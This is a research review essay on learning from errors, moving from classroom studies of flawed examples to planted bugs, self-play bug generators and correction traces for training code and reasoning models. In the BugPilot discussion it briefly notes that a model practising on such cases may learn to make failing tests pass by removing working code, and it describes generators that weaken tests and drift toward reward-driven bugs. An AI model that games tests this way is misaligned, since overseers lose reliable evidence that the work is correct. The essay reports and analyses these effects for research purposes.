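Metcalfe, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from errors versus explicit instruction*, used students' own unintended errors to teach algebra in a New York school. Over two years, 175 eighth-graders prepared for a state examination with four teachers. The teachers covered part of the material in eight ordinary lessons. For the rest, students took four short tests, and the teacher spent the session after each test on the students' mistakes. Scores rose by 3.48 percentage points per hour of teaching with the error sessions and 2.09 with the ordinary lessons.

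Those figures leave out the time students spent taking the tests. In total, students gained 10.6 points on material taught through errors and 12.7 on material taught the ordinary way, not a significant difference. Each method took students six hours, so teaching from errors saved time only for the teachers. Students gained about 1.8 points an hour when taught through errors and 2.1 when taught the ordinary way.

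The results also varied between teachers. Two of them concentrated on the mistakes most common in their classes, yet one achieved the largest gains of the four with this method and the other the smallest. From recordings of the lessons, Metcalfe and colleagues concluded that discussing with students why they had gone wrong worked better than leading them to the correct solution. Four teachers are too few to establish this, but it fits the evidence that flawed examples need explanations.

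People often fail to learn from their own errors without support. Tulis and Dresel (2025), in *Effects on and consequences of responses to errors*, attribute this partly to emotion, since mistakes are unpleasant and can discourage learners from examining their causes. In their experiment with 195 undergraduates, students who had read advice stressing the harm errors do were less persistent after making a mistake. This emotional obstacle has no obvious counterpart in language model training.

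### When errors stick

Psychologists traditionally advised teachers to prevent errors, on the theory that a wrong answer competes with the right one in memory. Teachers still worry that pupils will adopt the mistakes they see. The algebra worksheets did not appear to have this effect, since students who explained the displayed errors made them about as rarely as students who saw only correct solutions.

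But those students knew that the displayed step was wrong and had to explain why. Errors are harder to fix when nobody corrects them. Metcalfe and colleagues note that people who make a mistake on a test and get no feedback rarely correct it when they retake the test.

In *Copying allowed*, Große (2018) gave 139 seventh-graders either correct or incorrect examples to use with mathematical problems. Some pupils could look at the example while they solved a problem, and others saw the example and the problem one after the other. Correct examples led to better results both during practice and on the later test. Pupils may have copied the errors, but they may also just have had less to learn from a wrong solution.

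Mera and colleagues' review describes experiments by Baddeley and Wilson (1994) in which patients with amnesia learned better when the procedure kept them from making errors. Baddeley and Wilson attributed this to the patients' reliance on implicit memory, which brings up the strongest response without any recollection of where it came from. A healthy person who guessed "food" for "taste – ?" can remember that the guess was wrong, but for a patient who has forgotten the correction, the guess has only made "food" more likely to come to mind. Later evidence is mixed, and some studies suggest that making errors leads to more robust learning in the long run even for people with impaired memory.

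### What to expect of a language model

The analogy with students is weakest here. A student can read that Himanshu used 24 and −2 without practising the error, but supervised fine-tuning trains a model to write any planted error that developers leave unmasked. A model can learn to write certain wrong statements only after words such as "a common mistake is". In a correction trace, though, the error usually appears where a correct step would, and the correction comes afterwards. Nothing before the error distinguishes the text from an ordinary solution, so the model may learn to make the mistake in ordinary solutions too.

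With that difference in mind, the research on people suggests four predictions:

1. Explained errors should teach a model more than bare ones. A training text that gives the reason a step is wrong should help more than one that only replaces the step. The evidence from students is strongest here, but the prediction could fail if a model learns to write plausible explanations without using them to find errors.

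2. Stronger models should gain more, especially from texts that don't point out the error. The evidence from students is divided, and weaker models may do better with easier errors or with a mixture of flawed and correct solutions.

3. A model's own errors should teach it more than borrowed ones. For models there is a reason that has nothing to do with human memory: own errors are the ones the model will have to catch in use. The prediction could therefore hold even if the psychological explanations don't apply.

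4. Models should absorb errors that nobody corrects. Because training can directly raise the probability of the wrong tokens, a model is probably at greater risk of this than a student who reads the same flawed solution.

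## How planted errors are made, and how realistic they are

If models learn most from errors like their own, developers should plant errors that resemble the mistakes models actually make. Such errors are hard to produce. Changing a digit in a correct calculation takes one line of code, but the result may look nothing like a mistake a model would make there.

Most of this research uses computer programs, because running a program is an easy way to check both the error and the repair. Software projects usually come with tests, which run parts of the code and compare the results with the right answers. An edit has broken something if a test that passed before it now fails, and a repair has probably worked if every test passes afterward.

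The usual final evaluation is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives the project's code and a description of the problem, and tries to change the code so that the tests pass. Its resolve rate is the share of problems it fixes.

### Swapped symbols and requested bugs

*SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) planted about 50,000 bugs in 128 Python projects and compared several ways of making them. In the crudest method, a program picks a function and makes a random rule-based edit, such as deleting a condition or a loop or changing an operator. This costs almost nothing, and about 40% of the edits break at least one test.

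The other methods use a language model. When asked to put a bug in a function, the model breaks a test 56% of the time. When it sees only the function's first line and description and has to write the rest, it breaks a test 35% of the time, even without being asked for a bug. Yang and colleagues also had a model undo past changes to a project, which broke a test 34% of the time.

To compare these bugs as training material, Yang and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet repair bugs of each kind, then fine-tuned a small model to find and fix bugs, using 507 successful repairs of one kind at a time. The model resolved 9.2% of SWE-bench Verified after training on undone changes, 8.8% after rewritten functions, 8.6% after rule-based edits and 5.7% after requested bugs. The first three figures are too close to separate, but the model seems to have learned less from requested bugs than from random rule-based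 edits. A typical requested bug changed 3 lines, a rule-based one 5 and a rewritten function 24. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because the last two kinds worked about equally well.

A failing test shows that an edit broke something, but the bug may still not be worth studying. *SWE-Hub* (2026) points out that flipping a single comparison can make a test fail but teaches a model little. Edits confined to one function also can't reproduce failures that show up in a distant part of the project.

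Earlier bug detectors trained on crude planted errors could do badly on real ones. They were small, specialised models trained on correct programs in which researchers had swapped a variable or an operator at random. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) reports that when a detector that was nearly perfect on such bugs was tested on real ones, its recall, the share of bugs it found, fell by 56%. When correct code was added in realistic proportions, its precision, the share of its warnings that were right, was 3%. Correct code can outnumber buggy code by about 2,000 to 1, so a detector that flags 1% of correct code raises about 20 false alarms for every bug. The detector flagged nothing when trained only on a few hundred real bugs. Training it on planted bugs first, and then on the real ones surrounded by plenty of correct code, raised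 precision to about 65% for one type of bug, but it then found only 14% of the bugs.

Language models now start with a broad knowledge of code, so they can write far more varied errors than a random swap produces. Training has also become easier in one respect, because most of it is now in repair, where a failing test or a bug report shows the model that something is wrong and false alarms hardly arise. False alarms return when models have to judge code without such help. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), twelve models reviewed designs for computer hardware. They missed 28 of 504 real bugs, which language models had written, and only 9 of 504 planted ones in the same designs. They also rejected more than a fifth of the correct designs, a problem that can't be measured with planted bugs.

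### Errors from a list

Developers can control the variety of errors they request by giving the model a list of error types. *FormalRx* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this for translations of mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. A translation can be valid Lean but have the wrong meaning, for example because subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0.

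Wang and colleagues listed 28 types of error. Claude Sonnet 4 took 17,825 correct translations and wrote a wrong version of each one for every error type that could apply. The researchers discarded versions that Lean rejected and had the model check the error labels in a second pass, which left 52,521 wrong translations. In a manual check of 200, 98% of the labels were right.

They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to say whether a translation was wrong, name the type of error, locate it and correct it. They scored the first judgement with $F_1$, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

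$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The model scored 0.881 on planted errors and 0.596 on naturally occurring ones. Much of that drop may come from the different proportions of wrong translations in the two tests. About three quarters of the translations in the planted test were wrong, so a model that called every translation wrong would score 0.86. In the natural test about a third were wrong, and the same strategy would score 0.50.

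Comparing different models on the same test is fairer. Before training, the model scored 0.833 on planted errors and 0.565 on natural ones, so training helped slightly with both. GPT-5-mini, which had no such training, scored 0.877 and 0.740, so the trained model had caught up with it on planted errors but was still far behind on natural ones. Training helped much more with locating errors, raising accuracy from 40% to 75%, but the natural test had no location labels, so this gain may be limited to planted errors.

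### Bugs that nobody asked for

Programmers usually introduce bugs by accident while trying to do something else. Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) imitated this in *BugPilot*. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 a software project and told it to choose and add a new feature, changing at least two files, without breaking anything that already worked. If a test failed afterwards, they kept the result as a bug. For comparison, they told the same model to insert subtle bugs that nobody could find without a debugger.

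They then measured how often three models could fix bugs from each source:

| Source of the bugs | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human changes, undone | 63.5% | 32.8% | 68.7% |
| SWE-smith | 65.9% | 29.4% | 77.5% |
| Inserted on request | 54.6% | 13.4% | 67.8% |
| Caused while adding a feature | 41.4% | 18.5% | 53.4% |

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 had the most trouble with the accidental bugs, but GPT-4o did worse on the requested ones. Difficulty is also a poor guide to realism. The accidental bugs had a mix of types similar to that of human-written bugs, but they came in much larger changes. The average change touched 4.2 files and added 416 lines, about half of them documentation. The real problems in SWE-bench Verified averaged 1.2 files and 6 lines.

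Some of the accidental bugs are arguably not bugs. In one of Sonwane and colleagues' examples, the new feature improved the contrast of a colour scheme, and a test failed with the message "congrats, you improved a contrast!" and a request to update the stored values. In another, the model added a module to a library, and a test failed because the new module was not on its list of expected modules. A model that practises on such cases learns to make the tests pass again, which may mean removing working code.

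The abstract of *BugPilot* reports that training on accidental bugs gives results 2% better with half the data (1,200 bugs instead of 3,000). The introduction compares 1,200 training examples with 2,300. The results table shows neither comparison. Sonwane and colleagues started with a 32-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on about 5,600 repairs, which resolved 49.9% of SWE-bench Verified. They then added 1,200 repairs from one source at a time. The rate stayed at 49.9% with requested bugs and rose to 50.5% with more SWE-smith bugs, 50.7% with undone human changes and 51.9% with accidental bugs.

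With equal amounts of data, training on accidental bugs beat training on requested ones by about two percentage points, or ten problems out of 500. Repeat runs of the same model disagreed often enough that chance could easily produce a gap of one point, so this result is suggestive at best. A 14-billion-parameter model got slightly worse when fine-tuned on the accidental bugs, falling from 41.1% to 40.4%. Accidental bugs may well be better training material, but these figures don't show that using them halves the data a developer needs.

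### Judging realism

*BuggyMLE* (2026) rates planted bugs in machine-learning code from 1 to 5 for realism. The lowest-rated bugs are open sabotage, with invented comments to justify it. One of the highest-rated bugs confuses the order of a sorted list with the ranks of its items. Suppose items 0, 1 and 2 have scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5. Sorted from lowest to highest score, the items come in the order 1, 2, 0, but the ranks of items 0, 1 and 2 are 2, 0 and 1. Both answers contain the same three numbers, the code runs without an error, and programmers do make this mistake.

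Real bug fixes can be used to produce such bugs in bulk. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-at-Scale*, collected 13,407 bug fixes from software projects and reversed them, so that each became an example of correct code turning into buggy code. They fine-tuned a model on these examples to write new bugs. In a second version, the model describes a change in words, and another model carries it out without being told that it will cause a bug.

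Three software engineers compared generated bugs with real problems from SWE-bench Verified and chose the one they would be more likely to meet at work. They chose the generated bug 56% of the time for the first version and 61% for the second. They chose bugs from rewritten functions at most 52% of the time, and bugs inserted on request much less often. *BugPilot* also produced realistic bugs, but fewer of them, because adding a feature often broke nothing.

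A perfect imitation would win about half of these comparisons. A score of 61% suggests that the engineers were judging how typical a bug looked, which is slightly different from how closely it resembled the real ones. The generated bugs were also much harder. Four recent models fixed 70% to 97% of the real problems and 17% to 37% of the second version's bugs. The real problems have been public since 2024, so they may have been in the models' training data. The generated bugs also came with descriptions written by a model, which may leave out details a person would mention.

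Other researchers have also found planted bugs hard to recognise. In *WitnessGym* (2026), two language models compared 700 planted bugs with 700 historical ones without being told which were which, and judged the planted ones favourably. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) found no evidence that experts could reliably tell its planted bugs from natural ones. But even if each planted bug looks natural, the collection can contain too many of one kind. *RXSynth* (2026) cites research in which a model trained on synthetic bugs selected for their similarity to real ones did better than one trained on a larger, unselected set.

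All these comparisons ask whether a bug could have come from a real software project, not whether it resembles the trained model's own errors.

### A bug generator and a fixer in one model

A fixed collection of bugs becomes too easy as the model improves. In self-play, the model instead makes its own exercises, alternating between a generator role that puts bugs into correct programs and a fixer role that repairs them. Reinforcement learning trains both roles.

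Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, used a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. For each bug, the fixer makes four separate attempts at a repair and earns 1 for each repair that passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. If $\rho$ is the share of attempts that succeed, the generator earns

$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the bug is invalid} \\ 1 & \text{if } 0.25 \le \rho \le 0.75 \\ -0.2 & \text{if } \rho = 0 \text{ or } \rho = 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

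A bug is invalid if the program no longer runs or still passes every test. When the fixer gets four attempts at a bug, the generator earns 1 if one, two or three of them succeed, and loses 0.2 if all or none do. As the fixer improves, the generator has to find harder bugs to keep earning the reward.

This formula doesn't reward realism. Many strange edits can make a test fail, so the generator can drift towards bugs that are hard for the fixer but that nobody would write. To test whether this happens, Choi and colleagues built BugSourceBench, which pairs the same 127 programming tasks with buggy solutions from four sources. During plain self-play, the fixer kept getting better at fixing the generator's bugs, but its performance on bugs written by people improved at first and then got worse.

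These "human" bugs are also planted. Two annotators were instructed to make one to four small changes to correct solutions, and they tried to imitate realistic mistakes. The decline therefore shows that the fixer became somewhat worse at repairing one kind of planted bug while being trained on another.

To limit the drift, Choi and colleagues anchored the training to 900 reference bugs from other tasks, drawn equally from the four sources. They sometimes gave the fixer a reference bug instead of a generated one. They also paid the generator a bonus for valid bugs that resembled the reference bugs:

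$$r_{\text{anchored}} = r + 0.2 \times \text{clip}(s - B)$$

To calculate $s$, a separate model turns each edit into a list of numbers and measures how close it is to the five most similar reference edits. $B$ is the running average of $s$ for recent bugs, so the bonus rewards the generator only for bugs that are more realistic than the recent average. The clip function keeps the bonus within fixed limits so that test results still matter most. Plain self-play fixed 29.1% of the bugs on average. Adding only the reference bugs raised this to 29.5%, adding only the bonus raised it to 30.9%, and adding both raised it to 36.1%.

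The gain was very uneven across the four sources:

| Source of the bugs | Before training | Plain self-play | Anchored self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted by annotators | 58.3% | 63.7% | 65.0% |
| Model errors edited by annotators | 30.8% | 31.5% | 37.0% |
| Errors by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 7.1% | 8.7% | 21.3% |
| Errors by gpt-oss-20b | 7.0% | 12.6% | 21.3% |

In this table, plain self-play improves performance on the annotators' bugs, although the training curves show a decline. The two results probably differ because Choi and colleagues used separate tasks to choose which stage of training to report. Elsewhere in the paper, plain self-play scores only 31.7% on the same bugs, and with a different starting model it ends slightly below where it began. The drift seems real, but its size depends heavily on when training stops.

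Qwen2.5-Coder-7B is also the model that Choi and colleagues trained, so the bugs in its row are its own errors from trying to solve the tasks. Before training, it fixed 58.3% of the bugs that annotators had planted but only 7.1% of its own. This is partly because its own errors come from tasks it found hard, while an annotator's bug leaves most of a correct solution in place. Claude Sonnet also fixed more of the annotators' bugs (81%) than of Qwen's (45%).

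Plain self-play barely changed how often the model fixed its own errors. Anchored self-play tripled that rate, but a quarter of the reference bugs were errors the same model had made on other tasks. When all the reference bugs came from the human sources, the rate reached only 11.8%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to depend on including some of the model's own errors in the training.

### Self-play in whole projects

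In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran self-play in complete software projects. Their generator works out how to run a project's tests, plants a bug and removes or weakens the tests that would reveal it. The fixer gets the missing tests back as its only description of what the code should do. To make sure that every changed file contributes to the bug, an automatic check restores one file at a time and confirms that at least one failing test then passes.

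If the fixer succeeds in a share $s$ of its attempts, with $s$ between 0 and 1, the generator's reward is $1 - 1.8s$. The reward is 0.55 for a bug that the fixer repairs one time in four, and $-0.35$ for one that it repairs three times in four. Wei and colleagues also tried a reward that depended only on whether the bug was valid. It worked almost as well, perhaps because a single noisy number gives little information about what makes a bug useful.

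The instructions for making bugs mattered more. When told only to introduce a bug, the generator soon settled on one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1, and the fixer learned least from these. The fixer learned more when the generator had to remove large pieces of code while keeping the project running, and most when the generator also undid some of the project's past changes. The fixer also practiced on its own failed repairs.

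During training, the model's resolve rate rose by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of problems. Throughout, it scored higher than a model trained by reinforcement learning on problem descriptions and tests that people had written or selected. Working with existing code and its history may have kept the bugs realistic, but Wei and colleagues, unlike Choi's group, did not compare results by the source of the bugs.

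Self-play can also produce many bugs that teach nothing. The usual training method compares several attempts at the same bug and favours those that scored above the group's average. If all the attempts fail, or all succeed, there is nothing to favour. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-growth*, looked at 63 bugs with four attempts each. All four attempts failed on 47 bugs and all four succeeded on 3, so 79.4% of the bugs gave no signal. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of a mixed result is

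$$1 - p^4 - (1-p)^4.$$

This is 88% when $p$ is 50% but only 19% when $p$ is 5%, so a generator that makes its bugs too hard wastes most of the fixer's practice.

Liang and colleagues added a stronger model as a teacher, which is not itself trained. The teacher repaired 17 of the 47 bugs that the fixer had failed to repair at least once in four attempts. When the teacher reliably repairs such a bug, the fixer first learns from those repairs by supervised fine-tuning. The fixer then practises by reinforcement learning on bugs that it sometimes repairs but the teacher repairs more often. The generator earns a reward for bugs that are useful in either stage.

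After two more rounds of training, the fixer's resolve rate on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 27.7% to 31.7%. Self-play without a teacher reached 29.1%, and a simpler combination of self-play and teacher reached 29.9%. Fine-tuning on the teacher's repairs of SWE-smith bugs, without self-play, reached 30.8%, which differs from the full method's result by no more than the normal variation between runs. Self-play had a clearer advantage on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks not used in training. The full method raised the success rate there from 11.0% to 17.2%, while fine-tuning on the teacher's repairs lowered it to 9.8%.

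## Training on a mistake followed by its correction

A correction trace is a training text that contains a wrong step, a signal that the step is wrong, and then the right step. It doesn't indicate in advance that there is a mistake, whereas a model that repairs planted bugs is given a finished program and told that it is broken.

### Inside a correction trace

Ye and colleagues trained models on artificial word problems, one of which asks how many backpacks a school has. The solution works out one quantity per sentence. In a correction trace, part of it goes like this:

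1. Correct step: each dance studio has 17 school daypacks.
2. Planted error: the solution starts to define the number of school daypacks in each film studio. That number depends on the number of messenger backpacks, which the solution hasn't worked out yet.
3. Recognition: a special token, BACK, marks the unfinished sentence as a mistake.
4. Repair: the solution defines the messenger backpacks instead. Each film studio has 13.

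Supervised training on such a text minimises a number called the loss. For a text with tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$ that answers a question $x$, the ordinary loss is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}).$$

Less probable tokens add more to the loss. A token to which the model assigns a probability of 2% adds 3.9, and one with a probability of 25% adds 1.4. Training lowers the loss by making every token in the text more probable, including those in the planted error.

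Loss masking multiplies each term by a number $m_t$, which is 0 for the tokens of the planted error and 1 for all the others:

$$L_{\text{masked}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

*Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses this formula for texts that contain a wrong answer, then a critique and a revision. The error stays in the context, so the model still learns to write the signal after the error and the right step after the signal. But masking doesn't train the model to avoid the error, because the masked tokens add nothing to the loss, however probable they are.

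With or without masking, the model learns to detect a mistake at the token that follows a phrase such as "Define Film Studio's School Daypack as". That token is BACK if the quantity can't be computed yet, and otherwise a letter that stands for the quantity. The texts contain correct steps as well as planted errors, so the model also practises leaving correct steps alone.

Other developers vary the signal and the source of the errors. *LogicTrack* (2026) uses about 6,000 texts, some with one correction, some with several and some with none. It keeps a wrong step only if everything before it is correct, so that the model has a single mistake to react to. *Open-OmniCoach* (2026) trains models to answer questions about videos. A teacher model writes the correction in words, based on evidence from the recording. The project used 17,400 traces built from the trained model's own errors.

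### Half the steps wrong, and better results

Ye and colleagues' study, from August 2024, is an early result on small models trained from scratch. It is unusually well controlled because a program generated the problems and their solutions, which guaranteed that the planted errors were wrong and their corrections right. The program also made the arithmetic trivial. Each operation combines two numbers modulo 23, so 17 + 13 is 7. The main remaining mistake is starting on a quantity before working out everything it depends on, which GPT-4 also did on the same problems.

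The models used the architecture of GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million parameters. Each trained on about 39 billion tokens of problems that needed up to 15 operations to solve, and was tested on problems that needed up to 23. A solution counted as correct only if every step was right. A second series, with longer problems, gave similar results.

Ye and colleagues controlled the number of planted errors with a retry rate $r$. Before each correct step, the program inserts an error with probability $r$, then a second one with probability $r$ again, and so on. The average number of errors per correct step is

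$$r + r^2 + r^3 + \cdots = \frac{r}{1-r}.$$

A rate of 0.2 gives one error for every four correct steps, and a rate of 0.5 gives one for every correct step. Errors make solutions longer, and every model trained on the same number of tokens, so the models trained on more errors trained on fewer problems. This should have put them at a disadvantage.

They did better anyway. These are the results on problems with 23 operations, in the version that puts the question before the description:

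| Retry rate | Without masking | With masking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no errors) | 78.3% | – |
| 0.05 | 78.8% | 82.3% |
| 0.1 | 81.7% | 84.0% |
| 0.2 | 88.3% | 90.9% |
| 0.5 | 94.5% | 93.2% |

Each figure is the best of four results, from two training runs and two ways of generating answers, so small differences between figures mean little. Masking seems to help at low rates in this table, but it made almost no difference on average across all the test sets. At a rate of 0.5, the average was 97.5% without masking and 97.7% with it, compared with 91.8% for error-free training.

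The research on students suggested that errors need explanations, but BACK gives no reason for rejecting a step. The reason is nearly always the same in these problems, so the model may not need an explanation. Explanations could matter more in traces that cover many kinds of mistakes.

### Why the model still prefers correct steps

At a retry rate of 0.2, a training solution with 20 steps contains five planted errors on average, so a model that simply copied its training texts would have made many mistakes. The trained models used BACK fewer than 0.3 times per problem at this rate. At a rate of 0.5, they used it two to four times per problem, and masking reduced this number.

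A small example, based on one that Ye and colleagues give in a footnote, shows why. Suppose that at some point in a solution there are 2 correct next steps and 8 wrong ones, and that the retry rate is 0.5. Half of the training texts continue with a correct step and half with an error. If the texts spread both halves evenly, a model that has learned these proportions gives each correct step a probability of

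$$0.5 / 2 = 0.25$$

and each wrong step a probability of

$$0.5 / 8 = 0.0625.$$

Errors are as common as correct steps in total, but each particular error is only a quarter as likely as each particular correct step. A program that always picks the most probable continuation will therefore never pick an error. A program that picks at random can also favour likelier options. If it squares the probabilities and rescales them (a "temperature" of 0.5), it picks a correct step 80% of the time.

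This protection depends on the errors being spread across many different mistakes. If one mistake accounted for all the planted errors, it would have a probability of 0.5, twice that of either correct step, and the model would choose it. Real mistakes by people and models tend to cluster. For example, pupils often add fractions by adding the numerators. Masking may therefore matter more for realistic errors than for the random ones Ye and colleagues used. *Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking* (2025) masks wrong thoughts and actions to keep the model from learning them.

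### Finding an error and doing something about it

Ye and colleagues also tested whether a model needs correction traces. They took models trained only on error-free solutions and added a small probe that used the models' internal states to predict whether a quantity was ready to be computed. The probe was right 99% of the time, so detecting errors seemed to require little beyond ordinary training.

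Ye and colleagues then used the probe during generation. If the probe found an error after a sentence, the program deleted that sentence and the model tried again, up to ten times per solution. On the version of the 23-operation test that puts the question last, this raised accuracy only from 78% to 80%. Training from the start on correction traces raised it to 95%. Letting the model follow up to 32 candidate solutions at once and keep the most probable one did not noticeably help. They conclude that error correction is a different skill from trying again at random.

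However, the 99% figure covers all the quantities in a problem, and most of those are easy to judge. The probe detected only about 60% of the mistakes the model actually made. This is expected, since a model rarely starts on a quantity that it can detect is not ready, so its errors are mostly the hard cases. Ye and colleagues also tried a perfect detector, which had access to the right answer, and the same retry method then improved accuracy substantially. Detection was therefore still a large part of the problem, and the contrast between easy detection and hard repair is weaker than it first appears.

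It is also unclear how often the models trained on correction traces repaired their errors. They may have noticed and fixed more of them, or they may have learned to avoid them, since the traces repeatedly show which quantities are not yet ready to be computed. The low number of retries fits either explanation. Preventing the models from using BACK during the test would help separate the two. If accuracy stayed high, the benefit would come mostly from avoiding errors.

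### Errors that cost nothing to make

The perfect errors in these experiments came from a program that had access to how every quantity depended on the others. That information isn't available for ordinary solutions, so Ye and colleagues tried a much simpler method. They took a random later step from the same solution and inserted it too early, followed by BACK and the step that belongs there. This requires no understanding of the problem, but it is unreliable because the order of some steps doesn't matter, and the "error" may be a valid next step.

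At a retry rate of 0.1, the easily generated errors raised average accuracy from 91.8% to 95.5%, slightly more than true errors did at the same rate. The model seems to have learned from them not to skip ahead. Errors made by choosing any unused quantity from the problem, including ones the solution never needs, raised accuracy to 93.5% at best.

But at a rate of 0.5, where true errors worked best, training on the later steps lowered average accuracy to 74.6%. Masking made no difference, so the drop probably didn't come from the model learning to write the errors. False alarms are a likelier cause. Whenever the inserted step was in fact valid, the text trained the model to reject it, and masking doesn't prevent that. In line with this, models trained on later steps used BACK more often than those trained on true errors.

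In *RetrySQL*, Raczkowska, Belluzzo and colleagues (2025) tested the simple method of inserting later reasoning steps as errors. The task was translating questions into SQL, the language of database queries. They trained OpenCoder, an existing programming model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 9,135 examples, using reasoning steps written by GPT-4o. Training on error-free steps gave 54.7% correct queries on a standard test, compared with 58.7% when errors were added at a rate of 0.2.

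All five retry rates from 0.1 to 0.5 beat error-free training overall, which makes it less likely that the gain was luck. But results on the hardest questions were erratic, ranging from 34.6% at a rate of 0.4 to 43.3% at 0.3, compared with 39.5% for error-free training. The reported margins of error include variation between repeated answers from the same trained model but not between training runs, so they understate the uncertainty. This is a modest replication on a realistic task, with a much smaller gain than on the artificial one.

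Raczkowska and colleagues also report that the model was less confident just before BACK than just after it, and they take this as evidence that it had learned to correct itself. But the planted errors were random, which makes them harder to predict than the correct steps that follow, so a model that merely imitated its training texts would show the same pattern.

### Early training or late

Most developers start from a finished model, so it matters whether correction traces still work at that stage. Ye and colleagues' advice is to include them in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, and they strongly discourage trying to teach error correction by fine-tuning. Their evidence comes mainly from low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves each original table of weights $W$ unchanged and trains a small addition to it:

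$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

Here $\gamma$ is a constant, and $B$ and $A$ are narrow tables whose width is called the rank. For a 768 by 768 table, LoRA with rank 8 trains about 2% as many numbers as full fine-tuning, which changes all of $W$.

Ye and colleagues took models that had trained on error-free solutions and fine-tuned them on traces with a retry rate of 0.2. On the same test as in the first table, the results were:

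| Training | Without masking | With masking |
|---|---|---|
| Error-free pretraining only | 78.3% | – |
| Followed by LoRA, rank 4 | 59.4% | 73.0% |
| Followed by LoRA, rank 256 | 74.1% | 77.3% |
| Followed by full fine-tuning | 88.6% | 88.2% |
| Correction traces from the start | 88.3% | 90.9% |

LoRA failed at every rank in this test, and at low ranks it made the model worse, especially without masking. So the finding that masking is unnecessary doesn't extend to this kind of fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning worked, but it used as many tokens as the original pretraining, so Ye and colleagues count it as more pretraining. Still, the result shows that a model can learn from correction traces after long training on error-free solutions.

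LoRA may also have failed for reasons that had little to do with error correction. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets if it is applied to all of the model's layers. It falls behind when the data exceed its capacity, and when it is applied only to the attention layers, which control how the model draws on earlier tokens. Ye and colleagues applied LoRA to part of the attention layers and to the table that represents the input tokens, and trained it on tens of billions of tokens. Going by Thinking Machines' findings, that setup would struggle to learn almost any new skill.

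RetrySQL provides weaker evidence on this point than it appears to. Raczkowska and colleagues found that LoRA with correction traces reached at most 50.1%, and concluded that training all the parameters is necessary. They compared this with the 54.7% from training all the parameters on error-free data, rather than with LoRA on error-free data, so LoRA may have failed to teach the model SQL, regardless of its effect on error correction. Their successful runs trained an existing model on only 9,135 examples, which most developers would call fine-tuning.

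Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026) give direct evidence in *Search, Fail, Recover* that LoRA can work. They used a memory-saving version of it to train a 4-billion-parameter model on small Sudoku puzzles. The model learned from correct solutions and from its own failed attempts. Each failed attempt was paired with an instruction to return to an earlier position. The model solved 82% of a mixed set of puzzles, compared with 65% after training on correct solutions alone. The program around the model deleted the abandoned steps and left a short note about them, which is help that most language models lack. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) measured models' tendency to overlook errors in their own text that they would correct in a user's, and found that fine-tuning on correction traces reduced it by about three quarters. Wu and colleagues, however, saw little benefit from fine-tuning models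 on masked planted errors.

The evidence therefore doesn't support limiting correction traces to pretraining. It seems to matter more whether the training can change enough of the model and whether the traces suit the task.

### Correction in ordinary training data

Models get some practice at correcting mistakes from ordinary text, without any deliberately added errors. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) found that partly trained models, tested on reasoning about programs, began to comment on mistakes well before they could fix them. But such practice is scarce. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, searched 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web text and found that even these rarely showed a writer checking a result or abandoning a failed approach.

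Gandhi and colleagues tested whether training a model on more text that shows checking and backtracking helps it. They used a number puzzle called Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After the same reinforcement learning, a small Qwen model solved about 60% of the puzzles and a Llama model of similar size about 30%. Before that training, the Qwen model already checked its work and backtracked, while the Llama model hardly did. They then pretrained the Llama model further on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text with many examples of these habits, and after reinforcement learning it did about as well as Qwen. Pretraining on the same amount of text without these habits helped little.

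That is nearly 5,000 times less text than Ye and colleagues used for full fine-tuning. The comparison is loose, because much of the improvement came from later reinforcement learning, and the selected text also showed other habits, such as dividing a problem into parts. But it suggests that a small amount of text showing corrections, added late in training, can be enough if reinforcement learning follows.

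*How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of planted errors. A larger model rewrote solutions to competition mathematics problems so that each contained one error that was then recognized and corrected. A model with half a billion parameters scored 25.7% when trained on these solutions before reinforcement learning, compared with 20.8% when the solutions had no errors. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes a similar pattern in safety training, where models learned to abandon a harmful answer and start again. The effect was weak after supervised fine-tuning and much stronger after reinforcement learning.

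Developers have also put related material into the training of full-scale models. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a dataset for "mid-training", a stage that uses selected text after the bulk of pretraining. Two OpenAI models wrote the dataset's examples, which demonstrate seven thinking skills in tasks such as debugging a program. In short test runs, adding this dataset raised scores by about 14 points on a mathematics test and by 14 and 20 points on two programming tests. Another run, which added a second dataset and was compared with training on web text alone, gained about 7, 12 and 6 points on the same three tests.

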